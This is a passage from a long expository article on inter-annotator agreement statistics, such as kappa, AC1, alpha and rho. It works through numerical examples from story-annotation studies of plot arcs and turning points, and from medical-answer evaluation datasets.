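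If at least one rater flips a fair coin, the two agree half the time. The difficulty is that nobody knows how often raters guess. Gwet estimates it from how evenly they use the two labels, on the reasoning that an even split is a sign of guessing when the feature is in fact very rare or very common. With p for the average share of yes labels, the estimated probability of a guess is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an even split and close to 0 for a very uneven one. Half of that is AC1's chance agreement:

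AC1 = (po − pe) / (1 − pe), with pe = 2p(1 − p)

For the balanced stories, pe is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. For the skewed stories, pe is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / 0.905 ≈ 0.89. With more than two labels, pe is the sum of p(1 − p) over all labels, divided by the number of labels minus one. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), which recommends AC1 for skewed data, notes that AC1's chance agreement can never exceed 0.5. Kappa's chance agreement can come arbitrarily close to 1, which causes the paradox.

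In Gwet's model, the readers who are right 95% of the time guess on 10% of the stories and get half of those right. On 81% of the stories, neither reader guesses, and on another 9.5%, at least one guesses but they still agree. Leaving out those lucky agreements gives a "true" reliability of 0.81/0.905 ≈ 0.895. In the last two rows of the table, AC1 is very close to this value and kappa is far below it.

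### The dispute over AC1

AC1 has become much more popular. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, count 3 citations of Gwet's 2008 paper in 2010 and 160 in 2021. They also report that researchers had begun to be criticized for still using kappa, and they think this criticism is mistaken.

Vach and Gerke's main objection is to AC1's formula for chance agreement, 2p(1 − p). If two raters each say yes with probability p and label independently, this is the probability that they *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. With this formula, AC1 rises when one label becomes more common and observed agreement stays the same, whereas kappa falls because matching by chance has become more likely.

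This leads to strange results. Two people who say yes to 95% of the stories at random would agree on 90.5% of them. Their kappa would be 0, but their AC1 would be 0.895. Vach and Gerke give a more extreme case, in which two raters each say yes to 90% of the items and agree on 80%. That is the lowest agreement possible at those rates, because the raters never say no to the same item. Their kappa is −0.11, but their AC1 is 0.76.

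They also reject the argument that AC1 is less biased. Gwet measured bias as the distance from a true value defined by the same model that produced AC1, so it is no surprise that AC1 came closest. The 0.895 above has the same weakness, because it is the right target only if raters who don't know the answer guess "yes" or "no" with equal probability. An annotator who has noticed that almost every story ends happily would probably guess "yes".

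The two sides partly disagree about what chance means. Kappa's model allows for an annotator who guesses on every story, choosing each label as often as it appears in their own annotations. Gwet's model assumes that annotators guess on only some stories, with each label equally likely when they do. We can't tell from the labels alone which model is closer to what annotators do.

Still, I think (to borrow the numbers above) the comparison between careful and careless readers is the most useful test.

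When 95% of stories end happily, readers who are right 95% of the time have an AC1 of 0.89 and a kappa of 0.45. People who never open the stories can get an AC1 of 0.895 by each labelling a random 95% of them happy, but their kappa is 0. So AC1 is steadier when labels are skewed, but here it doesn't distinguish people who read the stories from people who don't. Kappa does, although 0.45 is low for readers this accurate.

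Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, cite simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several kappa estimators, but they agree with Vach and Gerke that switching to AC1 changes the underlying model instead of repairing kappa. To keep researchers from picking whichever coefficient is highest, they advise choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results and reporting it with the observed agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one other coefficient.

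They also point out that the value of agreeing on the common label depends on the task. Engineers inspecting an aircraft leave most of the boxes on a defect checklist empty, and their agreement that a defect is absent matters a lot. But people who argue over whether a drawing shows a rabbit or a duck will also agree that it doesn't show a horse, a cow or a pig. Adding those animals to the list of labels would raise their agreement without making them more reliable.

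### Two thousand medical answers

The dataset by Ahmed and colleagues has a real example of the paradox. Doctors wrote answers to 2,000 of the medical questions, and two other doctors independently judged whether each answer was correct and complete. The middle column shows their judgments, and the last column shows what we would expect if two people each rejected 5% of the answers at random.

| | Doctors | Random rejection |
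|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 1,804 | 1,805 |
| Only the first accepts | 96 | 95 |
| Only the second accepts | 96 | 95 |
| Both reject | 4 | 5 |

The labels are so skewed that chance agreement is 0.905, slightly above the observed agreement of 0.904, which makes kappa −0.011. AC1 for the same labels is 0.894. Ahmed and colleagues call kappa uninformative under such a skew and report AC1 next to it, but they "do not claim high chance-corrected agreement".

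Kappa seems at least somewhat informative here. Each doctor in the pair rejected 100 answers, so they could have rejected many of the same ones. A kappa of 0.60 would have required 62 shared rejections, but there were only 4. This is good evidence that the two doctors' rejections were almost unrelated.

Perhaps nearly all of the answers were fine, and the rejections were slips or matters of taste. Or perhaps some were wrong, and the doctors didn't notice the same errors. Both explanations fit a kappa near zero and an AC1 near 0.9. The researchers could have tested between them by mixing in some answers that they knew to be wrong. Ahmed and colleagues kept only the answers that both doctors accepted, but if the rejections were more or less random, the 196 discarded answers were no worse than the rest.

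Kappa is fragile when one label is very rare. In a second check, two annotators judged whether 500 rewritten questions were faithful to the originals. Each rejected five, but none of the same ones. Kappa was −0.010, while AC1 was 0.98. If they had agreed on one rejection, kappa would have been 0.19.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

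With Krippendorff's alpha, the researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. For story arcs, disagreement is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't. For ratings, it can be the squared distance between them, as in quadratic-weighted kappa. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, which is useful when only some of the annotators read each story.

The chance models differ in one respect. Cohen's kappa keeps each annotator's base rates separate. For alpha, all the annotators' labels go into one pool, and the expected disagreement is the disagreement between two labels drawn from it at random. The difference shows up when one reader is more lenient than the other. In the table of happy and unhappy endings used earlier to introduce kappa, both readers said "ends well" for 50 stories and "ends badly" for 20, and they disagreed on 30. Those 30 disagreements can split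 in different ways:

| Only A says "ends well" | Only B says "ends well" | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

Observed agreement is 0.70 in every row. In the last row, A is consistently more lenient than B, and kappa is higher than when the disagreements go both ways. This is the other paradox that Feinstein and Cicchetti described. Two people with different base rates would match less often by chance, so the same 70 matches exceed chance by more. Alpha stays the same because the pool contains the same labels each time.

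The last row shows that alpha and Cohen's kappa can differ even with two annotators, unordered labels and no missing data, although James writes that they are mathematically equivalent in this case. When the annotators have the same base rates, the two differ only by a small correction for sample size.

Alpha doesn't solve the problem of skew. For the 100 stories with 90 shared yes labels, it is −0.05, just like kappa.

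### The number of categories

Chance agreement also depends on the number of labels. If two readers match on 70% of the stories and use every label equally often, kappa is 0.40 with two labels, 0.63 with five and 0.65 with the seven story arcs. But matching on 70% of the stories is harder with seven labels than with two, so a longer list won't necessarily raise kappa.

Merging labels can raise or lower kappa. Readers A and B in the ten-story example had a kappa of 0.50 on the five-point scale. Merging the ratings into the groups 1–2, 3–4 and 5 removes all four disagreements and raises kappa to 1.00. With the groups 1, 2–3 and 4–5, all four disagreements remain, but chance agreement rises to 0.36 and kappa falls to 0.38. Researchers who merge categories after seeing the labels could therefore choose the grouping that gives the result they prefer.

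### Ties and narrow ranges

Rho also has weaknesses, such as its sensitivity to ties. Suppose reader A rates five stories 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and reader B rates them 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5. B never contradicts A's order, but rho is only 0.71, because B's ratings contain no information about the order of the first four stories. If B had given all five stories a 4, rho would be undefined.

A narrow range of stories has a similar effect. In the ten-story example, rho between A and B was 0.90. If the researcher had collected only stories 5 to 8, which both readers rated 3 or 4, rho would be 0. The readers would still never differ by more than a point, but one point would be the whole range of their ratings. Rho can therefore be low when all the stories are fairly suspenseful, and would be very high if a study mixed thrillers with stories that have almost no suspense.

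The Italian legal study by Piccioli and colleagues is another example. The two experts rated how coherent and readable the model's summaries were. They gave the same rating to 78.6% of the 28 summaries and were never more than a point apart, yet Pearson correlation and weighted kappa were both −0.11. Only one set of ratings fits the published averages and match rates. Both experts gave 22 summaries a 5. On four others, the first expert gave a 4 and the second a 5, and on the last two, the first gave a 5 and the second a 4. Rho on these ratings would also be −0.11.

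Piccioli and colleagues prefer AC2, the weighted version of AC1 for ordered scales, which was 0.98 for these ratings. They argue that kappa in such cases "measures the rarity of disagreement rather than its substance". AC2 does reflect how close the experts' ratings were. But nearly all the ratings were 5s, so the data can't show whether the experts would recognize a badly written summary, however high the AC2 is.

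### Labels without an order

A computer will calculate rho for story arcs if the researcher replaces the arcs with numbers, but the result is meaningless because it depends on the numbering. Suppose two readers label five stories and confuse "Cinderella" with "Rags to Riches" on two of them:

| Story | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man in a Hole | Man in a Hole |
| 2 | Icarus | Icarus |
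| 3 | Cinderella | Rags to Riches |
| 4 | Oedipus | Oedipus |
| 5 | Rags to Riches | Cinderella |

Rho is −0.60 if the researcher numbers the arcs alphabetically, from "Cinderella" to "Rags to Riches", and 0.60 if the numbers follow the order of the earlier table of definitions. Kappa is 0.50 either way.

A study that collects both arcs and turning points, like Tian and colleagues', needs at least two statistics. The two results aren't on a common scale, so a higher number for one kind of label doesn't show that readers found it easier to assign.

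| Type of label | Example | Suitable statistics | What to report with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered categories, two annotators | Story arc | Cohen's kappa | Observed agreement and the frequency of each label |
| Unordered categories, larger panels or missing labels | Story arc, with a different trio for each story | Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha | The same |
| Categories with one very common label | Whether a story has a happy ending, when most do | Kappa, with AC1 as a second view | The full table of counts |
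| Ordered ratings | Suspense from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa, alpha with a distance, or the ICC | The weights or ICC variant, and each annotator's average |
| Positions in a text | Sentence of the climax | ICC for absolute agreement, or alpha with a distance | The typical distance in sentences |
| Rankings | Stories ordered from least to most suspenseful | Spearman's rho | The number of ties |

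## What 0.90 and 0.62 say about that study

Tian and colleagues don't publish the raw agreement behind their rho or kappa, but their instructions and results give enough information to calculate some of what the two values can mean. The calculations below use inputs from published papers but don't appear in any of them.

### The instructions fix the order

If a researcher computes rho within a single story, two annotators who keep the prescribed order of turning points get a rho of 1.00 wherever they put their marks, even if one marks the first five sentences of *Jaws* and the other marks the last five.

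The only deviation the rules allow is a swap of the point of no return and the major setback. If one annotator makes it and the other doesn't, two events differ by one rank each. The squared differences add up to 2, and

rho = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.90

If two annotators follow the rules and mark all five events, the lowest value they can get is 0.90. An average of 0.90 within stories would mean that every pair of annotators disagreed about the order of those two events in every plot. That's hard to believe, because the two events are almost a quarter of the story apart on average in the films that Papalampidi and colleagues measured. Skipped events could lower the average (a swap among four marks gives 0.80), but the researchers discouraged skipping. They probably calculated the 0.90 some other way.

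### Five marks placed at random

A more likely method is to pool the turning points from all the stories into one list and correlate one annotator's positions with another's. The order of the events raises this correlation too, because every annotator places climaxes late and opportunities early.

To see how much, imagine two people who never read the stories. Each places five marks at random on a line that represents the text and labels them from left to right, from opportunity to climax. The marks divide the line into six stretches of equal average length, so their average positions are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6 of the way along.

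The two people's marks have nothing in common except these averages. Their correlation is therefore the share of the total variance that the averages account for. The variance of the five averages is 1/18, and the variance of a mark dropped anywhere on the line is 1/12, so

correlation = (1/18) / (1/12) = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

Ranking the marks doesn't change this, because they are spread evenly over the line. With n marks, the formula is (n − 1)/(n + 1), so a scheme with ten ordered events would give 0.82 to people who read nothing. (If both people also shuffle the third and fourth labels at random, 0.67 drops to 0.63.)

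These two people would be about seven sentences apart on average in a synopsis of ordinary length. Useless labels can therefore produce a pooled rho of 0.67, so the useful range of rho for this task starts at around 0.67 instead of 0.

### Labels for the wrong film

Random marks are still a generous comparison, because anyone who has seen a few films knows that the climax comes near the end and not five-sixths of the way through, give or take a lot. A tougher test is to compare the labels for one film with the labels for a different film. Two of the human-written synopses that Tian and colleagues print with their labels happen to be 32 sentences long:

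| Turning point | *The Dark and the Wicked* | *Fair Play* | Distance in sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Change of plans | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Point of no return | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| Major setback | 25 | 22 | 3 |
| Climax | 28 | 30 | 2 |

One story is about a demon on a Texas farm and the other is about two hedge fund analysts. If their labels were two annotators' labels for the same story, rho would be 1.00 and all five pairs would count as matches within three sentences. Only the exact-match rate, which would be 0, would reveal the mistake.

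Most pairs of films differ more than this one. Papalampidi and colleagues publish the average position of each turning point in 84 films and how widely it varies. The variance of the five averages is 789 (in squared percentage points of story length), and the average variance of a turning point around its own average is 83. Labels from two unrelated films would therefore have a correlation of 789 / (789 + 83) ≈ 0.905. Rho is 0.90 if the positions follow a bell curve around their averages.

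So a pooled rho of 0.90 is about what an annotator would get by labeling the wrong film. Tian and colleagues' annotators clearly did better than that, but the evidence comes from the test in which readers looked for the reference sentences:

| | Readers in the test | Labels from an unrelated film |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | 46.6% | about 10% |
| Within three sentences | 77.8% | about 58% |

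The last column again assumes bell curves and the spread in Papalampidi and colleagues' films. The 10% may be too low, because their baseline that always picked the usual position matched 28% of the reference labels, about twice what the same assumptions predict for it.

The 77.8% is a much smaller achievement compared with the 58% than with the share of an average synopsis that the seven-sentence window covers, which is only about 18%. The 46.6% is more impressive, because knowing roughly where climaxes belong is rarely enough to find the exact sentence.

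### Long synopses and short ones

The comparisons so far use positions as a share of the story's length. If the researchers correlated raw sentence numbers instead, differences in length would raise the correlation, because the climax of a 50-sentence synopsis will usually have a higher sentence number than the climax of a 25-sentence one, whoever marks it.

Papalampidi and colleagues' film synopses average 35.4 sentences, with a standard deviation of 8.4. Lengths like these have only a small effect on a pooled rho, raising it from 0.67 to about 0.70 for random marks. The effect is much larger when a researcher computes rho for one turning point at a time. Two people who mark the climax of every synopsis a little before the end, without reading it, would correlate at roughly 0.95 on sentence numbers. For the opportunity, they would correlate at only about 0.13, because a mark near the start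 barely moves when the text gets longer. On relative positions, both values would be 0.

The statisticians Bland and Altman pointed out that a high correlation between two methods of measurement is mostly a sign that the samples vary a lot. *A Nondestructive Indirect Approach to Long-Term Wood Moisture Monitoring* repeats the point in its comparison of two ways of measuring how damp wood is. The positions of turning points vary about as much as they can, from the first few sentences of a story to the last few.

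### What the 0.90 could be

The accuracy test doesn't show which calculation produced the value. Suppose that readers who came within three sentences without matching exactly were two sentences off, and that those farther away were six off on average. With the spread in Papalampidi and colleagues' films, the pooled correlation would be about 0.96, higher than the published value. Correlations calculated separately for each turning point, on relative positions, would average well below 0.90, unless the plots in the newer study vary far more than those films.

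The published 0.90 is somewhere in between. A few very large errors could explain it, as could swapped or skipped events, the use of raw sentence numbers, or readers in the accuracy test who were better or worse than the original annotators. The explanation matters because 0.90 would be excellent if calculated for each turning point on relative positions, but unremarkable if calculated for the pooled list.

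### Statistics that test placement

The simplest statistic for a position is the distance between two annotators' marks, measured in sentences or, as Papalampidi and colleagues did, as a share of the text. Distances need a baseline because climaxes cluster near the end, so even marks from unrelated films will be fairly close together. The table shows the distance between their two annotators' marks and the distance expected between marks from unrelated films. The last column is 1 minus the ratio of the first distance to the second, as in Krippendorff's alpha, so 0 means the annotators agreed no better than if they had marked different films, and 1 means their marks were identical.

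| Turning point | Two annotators, same film | Unrelated films | Agreement beyond the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 3.3% | 7.6% | 0.56 |
| Change of plans | 5.0% | 12.7% | 0.61 |
| Point of no return | 10.6% | 13.7% | 0.23 |
| Major setback | 1.1% | 9.5% | 0.89 |
| Climax | 1.5% | 5.3% | 0.71 |

Each row covers only five films, so the exact values mean little. But the point of no return stands out because the annotators were almost as far apart as if they had read different stories. If Papalampidi and colleagues had pooled the same labels into one correlation, it would have been 0.97 or 0.98, which would have hidden this disagreement.

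Another option is to compute rho separately for each turning point, using relative positions. Someone who doesn't read the stories gets 0 on average, which makes the value easy to interpret. Its weakness is that climaxes fall in a narrow range, so it works best when reported with the average distance.

Correlations also miss systematic differences between annotators, as they did with the suspense ratings. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives an example in which two raters' measurements have a Spearman's correlation of 0.93. When the data are modified so that the raters differ in one direction at low values and in the other direction at high values, the correlation is 0.94.

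The usual remedy in medicine is the limits of agreement that Bland and Altman introduced in 1983. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, a systematic review, found the method in 85% of the studies it covered. The researcher subtracts one set of measurements from the other and calculates

limits of agreement = average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

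If reader B marks the climax one sentence later than reader A on average, with a standard deviation of two sentences, the limits of agreement are −2.9 and 4.9. B's climax will usually fall between three sentences before A's and five after it. The limits show both the bias and the scatter in sentences, a unit that is easy to understand.

The method assumes that the differences roughly follow a normal distribution. The differences for turning points probably don't, since almost half of the readers' answers in the accuracy test were exact and more than a fifth were over three sentences off. A researcher could also report the share of large misses or plot the differences.

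None of these statistics handles annotators who mark different numbers of positions, which Tian and colleagues allowed for three of the five events. Software engineers have the same problem when they look for moments at which a program became slower or faster. In *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (2026), five people marked every such moment they saw in each of 1,154 series of measurements. The researchers scored each person against the other four with F1, which falls when someone marks points the others didn't or misses points they did. For stories, F1 would need a rule for how close two marks have to be to count as the same one, and its value would depend on that rule.

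### The agreement behind a kappa of 0.62

Kappa can be turned back into observed agreement if chance agreement is known. Rearranging the formula gives

po = kappa + (1 − kappa) × pe = 0.62 + 0.38 × pe

If annotators used all seven arcs equally often, pe would be 1/7 and observed agreement about 67%. But some arcs are much more common than others, so summing the squares of their published shares gives a better estimate of pe. Those shares come from the final labels, though, not from each annotator's own choices.

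| Basis for chance agreement | Chance agreement | Observed agreement if kappa is 0.62 | Kappa if observed agreement is 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven arcs used equally | 0.143 | 67% | 0.67 |
| Human plots | 0.195 | 69% | 0.65 |
| Both groups together | 0.246 | 71% | 0.63 |
| A round figure for comparison | 0.300 | 73% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4's plots | 0.327 | 74% | 0.58 |

The values in the third column barely change, so two annotators probably chose the same arc for about 70% of the plots. The exact figure depends on how the researchers handled three annotators per plot.

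The last column shows how one dominant arc lowers kappa. "Man in a Hole" alone contributes 0.26 to the chance agreement for GPT-4's plots. If annotators agreed on 72% of the plots in both groups, kappa would be 0.65 for the human plots and 0.58 for GPT-4's. Someone who saw only the kappas might conclude that GPT-4's plots are harder to label, even though the annotators agreed equally often on both.

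With three annotators and 71% agreement between pairs, all three chose the same arc for between 57% and 71% of the plots. For the other 29% to 43%, at least one annotator chose a different arc, and the researchers still had to settle on one label.

How serious those splits are depends on which arcs the annotators confused. When Tian and colleagues tested language models, they also gave partial credit, counting an arc as correct if it formed a hard pair with the reference label. They don't report agreement between annotators scored this way. That figure would be useful, but it would make agreement look better than it is, because chance agreement would be high. Two people assigning arcs at random in the published proportions would match or land on a hard pair 61% of the time, so even 90% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.74. For GPT-4's plots alone, chance agreement would be 72%.

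### Two scales with different zeros

Annotators who ignore the stories get a kappa of 0 for the arcs, but a pooled rho of 0.67 for the turning points, or 0.90 if they also know how films usually go. So 0.90 being higher than 0.62 doesn't show that readers agree better about turning points than about arcs.

Rescaling rho from one of these baselines doesn't help much. With a baseline of 0.67, a rho of 0.90 is (0.90 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.70 of the way to perfect agreement, a bit better than the arcs, but with a baseline of 0.90 it is 0, which is much worse. The result of the comparison depends on how much we assume a careless annotator knows about films, and the published data don't settle which assumption is right.

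Averaging the two values has the same problem. The mean is 0.76, but the annotators did not agree to that extent on any set of labels. The average would also rise if the researchers added more turning points to the scheme, because random marks correlate better when there are more of them in a fixed order.

The 0.62 is the more informative number. It is clearly above every chance figure in the table, and it means that two trained readers usually, but far from always, saw the same overall shape in a plot. The 0.90 shows that annotators followed the scheme and put its events in broadly the same parts of the stories. The exact matches, which measure whether they found the same events, came to a little under half.

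## How far readers agree in other story studies, and what counts as substantial

Tian and colleagues describe both their rho of 0.90 and their kappa of 0.62 as "substantial" agreement. The word almost certainly comes from a table in Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), which applies it to kappas from 0.61 to 0.80.

### Where the word comes from

The biostatisticians Landis and Koch demonstrated a general method for analyzing disagreement between observers, using data from an older study of multiple sclerosis. In that study, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted the same patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 64 of 149 Winnipeg patients (kappa 0.208) and 33 of 69 New Orleans patients (kappa 0.297).

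Landis and Koch named each range of kappa to keep their wording consistent. They admitted that the divisions were "clearly arbitrary" and recommended them as benchmarks for discussing this one example. The table shows their names beside a variant by the statistician Douglas Altman and the cut-offs of Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* includes Altman's variant.

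| Coefficient | Landis and Koch (kappa) | Altman (kappa) | Krippendorff (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | No label | Discard |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight | Poor | Discard |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | Fair | Discard |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | Moderate | Discard |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | Good | Discard below 0.667, tentative above |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | Very good | Good |

So a value of 0.62 is substantial, good or worthless, depending on the column.

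The neurologists' agreement reached "substantial" only under very lenient scoring. Landis and Koch recalculated kappa with more and more lenient rules, and the most lenient one counted two diagnoses as a match if they were no more than one class apart on the four-class scale. Under that rule, the doctors matched on 128 of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 64 of the 69 New Orleans patients, and the kappas rose to 0.596 and 0.789. Landis and Koch described this as "moderate" to "substantial" reliability.

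The names also make the numbers seem more precise than they are. The kappa of 0.297 came from 69 patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.45, which covers part of "slight", all of "fair" and part of "moderate". Tian and colleagues' 0.62 is 0.01 above the border between "moderate" and "substantial". If one pair of annotators had labeled all 440 plots, the margin of error would be about 0.06 either way. With three annotators per plot, it would be a little smaller.

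A rough model converts the cut-offs into reader accuracy for story arcs. Suppose that every plot has one correct arc, that the seven arcs are equally common, and that two readers make independent mistakes, picking a wrong arc at random. A kappa of 0.61 then corresponds to readers who are right 81% of the time, Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 to 84%, and 0.80 to 91%. Data that one researcher would call substantial can therefore fall a few points of accuracy short of what another would accept.

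### Krippendorff's stricter line

Krippendorff's scale comes from content analysis, in which researchers code texts such as news reports and draw conclusions directly from the counts. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes him as saying that researchers customarily require an alpha of at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is the "lowest conceivable limit" even for tentative conclusions. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for a text-coding program, adds that the cut-off should depend on what is at stake and be higher if a result could endanger someone's life. Mislabeling a story endangers no one, so story research has some room to use a lower cut-off.

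The strict line is there for the sake of replication. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff wants coders to be interchangeable, so that anyone with the right background can take the written instructions, work alone and produce the same data. If they can't, the data depend on who did the coding, and other scholars can't tell what the labels stand for. He writes that "for reliable data, there should be no ambiguity." He also warns that coders who discuss the instructions, or settle doubtful cases by consensus, produce "deceptively higher" agreement, which is poor evidence of whether a new team would get the same result.

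That is a good argument for measuring agreement, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be 0.8. According to Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, the number comes from a remark Krippendorff made in 1980 about content analysis. He observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant if reliability was below 0.8. Carletta herself helped extend the rule to kappa and computational linguistics in the 1990s.

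Unreliable labels can hide correlations. By the standard formula for measurement error, a true correlation of 0.30 between two variables shrinks to about 0.24 if both have a reliability of 0.8, and to 0.15 if both are at 0.5. A larger sample can make up for this, because a correlation of 0.15 is hard to detect with 100 stories but easy with 1,000. No single reliability cut-off is therefore right for both sample sizes.

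The argument also depends on errors being random. Reidsma and Carletta used simulated data to test what happens when they aren't. They generated 3,000 items, each with an input feature and a true label from a set of five. They then corrupted the labels to imitate human annotators with kappa values from 0 to 1, trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest. Because the data were artificial, they could check the network against the true labels as well as the corrupted ones.

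When the annotators' mistakes were random, the network largely ignored them. Even at low kappas, it scored better on the true labels than on the corrupted ones, because some of the errors counted against it were the annotators' mistakes. When the annotators overused one label instead, the network learned to overuse it too, and its score on the corrupted labels overstated its performance on the true ones. If the feature was very strongly related to the true label, the score was inflated only below a kappa of about 0.55. With a weaker relationship, it was inflated at kappas between 0.67 and 0.8, which researchers usually tolerate, and with the weakest relationship it could be inflated even above 0.8.

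This weakens the cut-off, because data below 0.667 can be usable and data above 0.8 can mislead. The experiment was about machine learning, but the same distinction matters for story labels. An annotator who picks "Man in a Hole" whenever a plot is hard to classify distorts a count of arcs more than one who guesses evenly among the plausible arcs, even if their kappas are the same. Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two annotators disagree. If one annotator's label still predicts the other's, the disagreement has a pattern.

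### Neither scale applies to rho

Landis and Koch named ranges of kappa, and Krippendorff set limits for alpha. For both coefficients, 0 means chance-level agreement. A pooled rho for turning points has no such fixed baseline, since people who never read the stories can reach 0.67 or more. Even if Landis and Koch's scale applied to rho, 0.90 would be "almost perfect" rather than "substantial".

Krippendorff objected to any use of correlation coefficients in reliability studies. They measure how well a line, Y = a + bX, predicts one coder's values from the other's, whereas agreement requires Y = X. If one coder always doubles the other's score and adds one, their scores correlate perfectly but don't agree.

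On J. A. Rosenthal's 1996 scale, any correlation above 0.7 is "very large", but such scales describe relationships between different things. A correlation of 0.7 between a film's budget and its ticket sales would be impressive, while the same value could be poor for two people marking the same climax in the same synopsis.

### The case for reporting correlation anyway

Amidei, Piwek and Willis, the strongest advocates of correlation in this debate, started from a survey. *Agreement is overrated* (2019) examined 135 papers that included human evaluation, published between 2008 and 2018 at conferences on natural language generation (computer programs that write text). Only 24 reported how well the judges agreed. Of those, nine used a coefficient that didn't suit their data, and five referred to a scale for interpreting the result. Almost none gave the number of items the agreement figure was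 based on.

The values were low. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.40 in the four papers that used it, Fleiss' kappa 0.53 in five, and Krippendorff's alpha 0.62 in five. By Krippendorff's standard, most of these evaluations were too unreliable to use. Tian and colleagues' 0.62 looks respectable next to these averages, although the comparison is loose because the judges in those papers were mostly rating the quality of generated text, not labeling plots.

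Amidei and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in judges' background knowledge, education and ideas about language, not to carelessness, and they think no guidelines will remove those differences. In a pilot study to develop guidelines for judging computer-generated questions, they revised their criteria several times, but some disagreement remained. In an earlier paper, *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (2018), Amidei, Piwek and Willis warned that a single-minded effort to reduce disagreement could reward text that is less like natural human language.

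So they ask the weaker question of whether one judge's ratings predict another's. They recommend reporting a correlation coefficient together with kappa. In their clearest example, three experts rated 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4 for correctness. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, which fails Krippendorff's test, but the correlation coefficient they used, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second nearly always gave a higher rating than the first, and the third a higher rating than the second.

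This is useful to know, and kappa alone would have missed it. But the contrast between 0.52 and 0.98 exaggerates the point, because both coefficients are extreme choices for a four-point scale. Fleiss' kappa gives no credit for near misses. Gamma ignores ties:

gamma = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (pairs in the same order + pairs in opposite order)

Gamma counts a pair of items only if each judge gave the two items different ratings. In the earlier example, where a reader rated four of five stories 4 and the last one 5, rho was 0.71 but gamma is 1.00. Amidei and colleagues chose gamma because their data had many ties, and they note that it tends to be higher than other correlations. A weighted kappa would have been a fairer compromise.

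On a yes-or-no scale gamma can be almost meaningless. In the pilot study, seven judges decided whether each of ten questions was fluent. The three native speakers of English had a kappa below 0.4 and a gamma of 1.00, which Amidei and colleagues read as a sign that they had strong but different ideas of fluency. If one judge accepts nine of ten questions and another accepts only one of those nine, they agree on 2 of the 10 questions and kappa is 0.02, but gamma is 1.00, based on a single pair of questions.

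The reverse can also happen. In another of their datasets, two judges had a gamma of −1 for whether 67 questions were of the right type, again on a two-point scale. The judges could have given opposite ratings to every question, or they could have disagreed on only two, with each judge marking down one question that the other accepted. Amidei and colleagues note that the pair's average across criteria would rise to 0.72 if the minus sign were dropped, but that would count a perfect reversal as perfect consistency.

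The objection to their proposal is that a correlation can hide disagreement about level, which matters for some claims. For example, a claim that 60% of machine-written stories have a weak ending depends on whose idea of "weak" the researcher uses. The three readers could have a gamma of 0.98 and still put the figure at 30%, 60% and 80%.

### When both readers could be right

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, goes further than Amidei and colleagues. She examines the machine-learning habit of combining several people's labels into one "gold" label, usually by majority vote, and treating the other labels as noise. This is fine for questions such as whether a picture contains a bird, but much less suitable for whether a comment is toxic, or what a person means when they answer "Everything ok?" with "I'm just mad at my agent".

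She calls plausible differences between labels "human label variation" and avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the two views can't both hold. She treats mistakes, such as slips of attention, as a separate category. Her evidence includes a 2019 study of whether one sentence follows from another, which found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data.

She recommends that researchers keep the variation by publishing every annotator's labels and whatever information about the annotators they can responsibly release. She also criticizes dropping the items on which people disagree, because it wastes data and can make the resulting models worse. Dropping them from a story study would leave a sample simpler than the stories it is supposed to represent, because the plots readers disagree about are probably the more complicated ones.

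For Tian and colleagues' arcs, this would mean recording a plot as two votes for "Man in a Hole" and one for "Double Man in a Hole" instead of choosing one label. If readers disagreed more often about the human plots than about GPT-4's, that might be because the human plots support more than one reading, which a table of final labels can't show.

Plank's position is hard to reconcile with that of Krippendorff, who treats a text segment with two codes as a confusion for someone to clear up. They differ partly because they want to use the labels for different purposes. Someone counting "Cinderella" plots needs to decide whether each plot is one, while someone studying how people read can use the variation in readers' labels. But Plank acknowledges that researchers using her approach still have to separate real variation from error, and that there is no settled method for doing so.

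Three labels per story aren't enough to explain a disagreement, because a two-to-one split looks the same whether the third reader had a defensible interpretation or skipped a paragraph. A good test is to give the same readers the same stories again some months later, which Amidei and colleagues recommend as a further check. A reader who calls *Jaws* a "Double Man in a Hole" both times probably chose that label deliberately.

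### Seven readers, two camps

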